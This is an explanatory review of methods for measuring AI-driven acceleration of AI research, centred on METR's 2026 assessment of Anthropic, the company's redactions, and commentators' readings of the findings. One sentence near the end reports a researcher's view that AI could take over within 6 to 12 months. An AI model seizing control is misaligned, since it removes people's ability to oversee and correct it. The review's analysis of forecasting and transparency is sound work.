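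Companies' predictions are rarely this exact. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, and a Redwood Research post tried to make that prediction precise enough to test. The author gave Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but wished it had also predicted intermediate milestones, and thought the prediction would probably turn out wrong. Milestones are useful because people who disagree about 2030 often expect much the same thing next year, and a test needs an early date on which their forecasts differ.

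Forecasters can also record what they believe about the present when companies keep the facts secret. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from spring 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. The author left these figures unchanged after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, so readers can still compare them with information released later.

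### Repeated randomised trials

A trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI measures how much time AI saves people, including the time they spend on prompting and checking. The saving should grow from one trial to the next if models are quickly becoming more useful, and stay about the same if the gains are mostly confined to benchmarks. A growing saving is strong evidence of progress, but a constant one wouldn't show that models had stopped improving, because slow code review could cancel the benefit.

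Many developers kept their most suitable tasks out of METR's second trial because they did not want to do them without AI. A trial comparing the newest model with a year-old one might work better, since nobody would have to work without AI. It would also measure a year's progress directly.

Trials need to be large to detect moderate changes. METR's first trial had 246 tasks. Two trials with the same margin of error would probably detect an increase in the time saved from 20% to 40%, but would usually miss an increase from 20% to 30%. Detecting the smaller increase would take more than 1,300 tasks in each trial. If a task takes two hours and developers earn $150 an hour, as in the first trial, their pay would come to about $400,000 per trial.

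Surveys are cheaper, but their answers are hard to trust. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the questions' wording and lack of detail, and noted that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its own May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. For example, a researcher who uses AI to draw ten unnecessary charts gains a lot of speed but little value.

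### Company records in a standard form

OpenAI and Google publish some records of how their agents perform at work. Naam wants Anthropic and the other companies to join them in a "race to the top" on transparency. To make the figures comparable, companies would have to agree on who estimates how long a task takes a person, whether unclear results count as failures, and whether an agent succeeds if a researcher steps in. They would also have to rerun a stored set of old requests with every new model. The success rate on those requests should rise if agents are improving. If researchers have just learned what to delegate, only the overall rate should rise.

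The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of how fast its research is moving. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) listed reasons why more code may not mean faster research. AI may use more lines to do the same job, or it may speed people up most on code they would otherwise have skipped, which is worth only 5% to 20% as much as their other code. If a researcher who used to write 100 lines now writes 300, and each extra line is worth a tenth of an ordinary one, output has tripled but its value has risen by only 20%. METR thinks internal data could partly resolve these questions, but companies have commercial reasons not to share it.

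Revenue is easier for outsiders to follow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. But the combined growth rate can rise without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. If two companies start with revenues of 80 and 20 and grow 3.5 and 10 times a year, their total grows 4.8 times in the first year and 6.2 times in the second. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can sustain its growth rate once it earns most of the revenue.

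### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Company data are most convincing when outsiders can examine them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined Anthropic's data between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

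METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
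| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

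METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that is right and progress has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks that factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

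Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The material it removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, was withheld, it said, to protect information that could help other developers. Even when METR had access to this evidence, it found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

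An earlier report shows why outside access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

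Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. She read METR's public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the redacted parts. A few days before her 6 November post, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

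### Three readings of the assessment

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Continued acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research even if computing power is fixed, and more research produces better models. Progress accelerates if each speed-up causes a larger one, but the effect fades if each causes a smaller one.

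Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, and the third a little stronger. He has the most doubt about the second. A doubling of progress without faster growth in computing power counts against the view that computing power already limits research tightly, but computing power could still become a limit later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs. In a version published six days later, he adds that his conclusions take METR's report "at face value", which matters because readers can't examine most of the evidence. He also stresses that the same findings support both conclusions, and that many people had noticed only the first.

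The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings but hardly changed his mind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he argues that the companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Others had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's findings added little for anyone who already trusted the companies' statements. But companies gain from appearing to progress quickly, so confirmation from an outside group should count for more than another statement from a company.

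Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause in development.

nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help caused the speed-up (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments). OpenAI's rate of progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since some of them had sped up earlier. METR partly agrees about late 2025, but its figure of 80% for the current speed-up draws on evidence that Anthropic removed.

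Naam calls those redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer, but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can follow the public scores, but people still disagree about what they show. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. nostalgebraist sees a change in the rate in the public scores alone. Later releases will help to settle this, because if the internal scores are accurate, models that Anthropic releases in the following months should reach similar scores when outsiders test them.

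The two explanations of the speed-up also imply different trends for 2027. If AI's help is the main cause, Anthropic's rate should keep rising, and OpenAI and Google should speed up again as their own agents improve. If Anthropic was only late in adopting a training method, it should stay on its new straight line and OpenAI on its old one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already somewhat above the earlier trend in September 2026, which is weak evidence of a second speed-up.

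Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, or whether the missing material on bottlenecks supports its conclusions. Another evaluator with the same access could check both, and so could a legislature. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read the full report without giving it to competitors.
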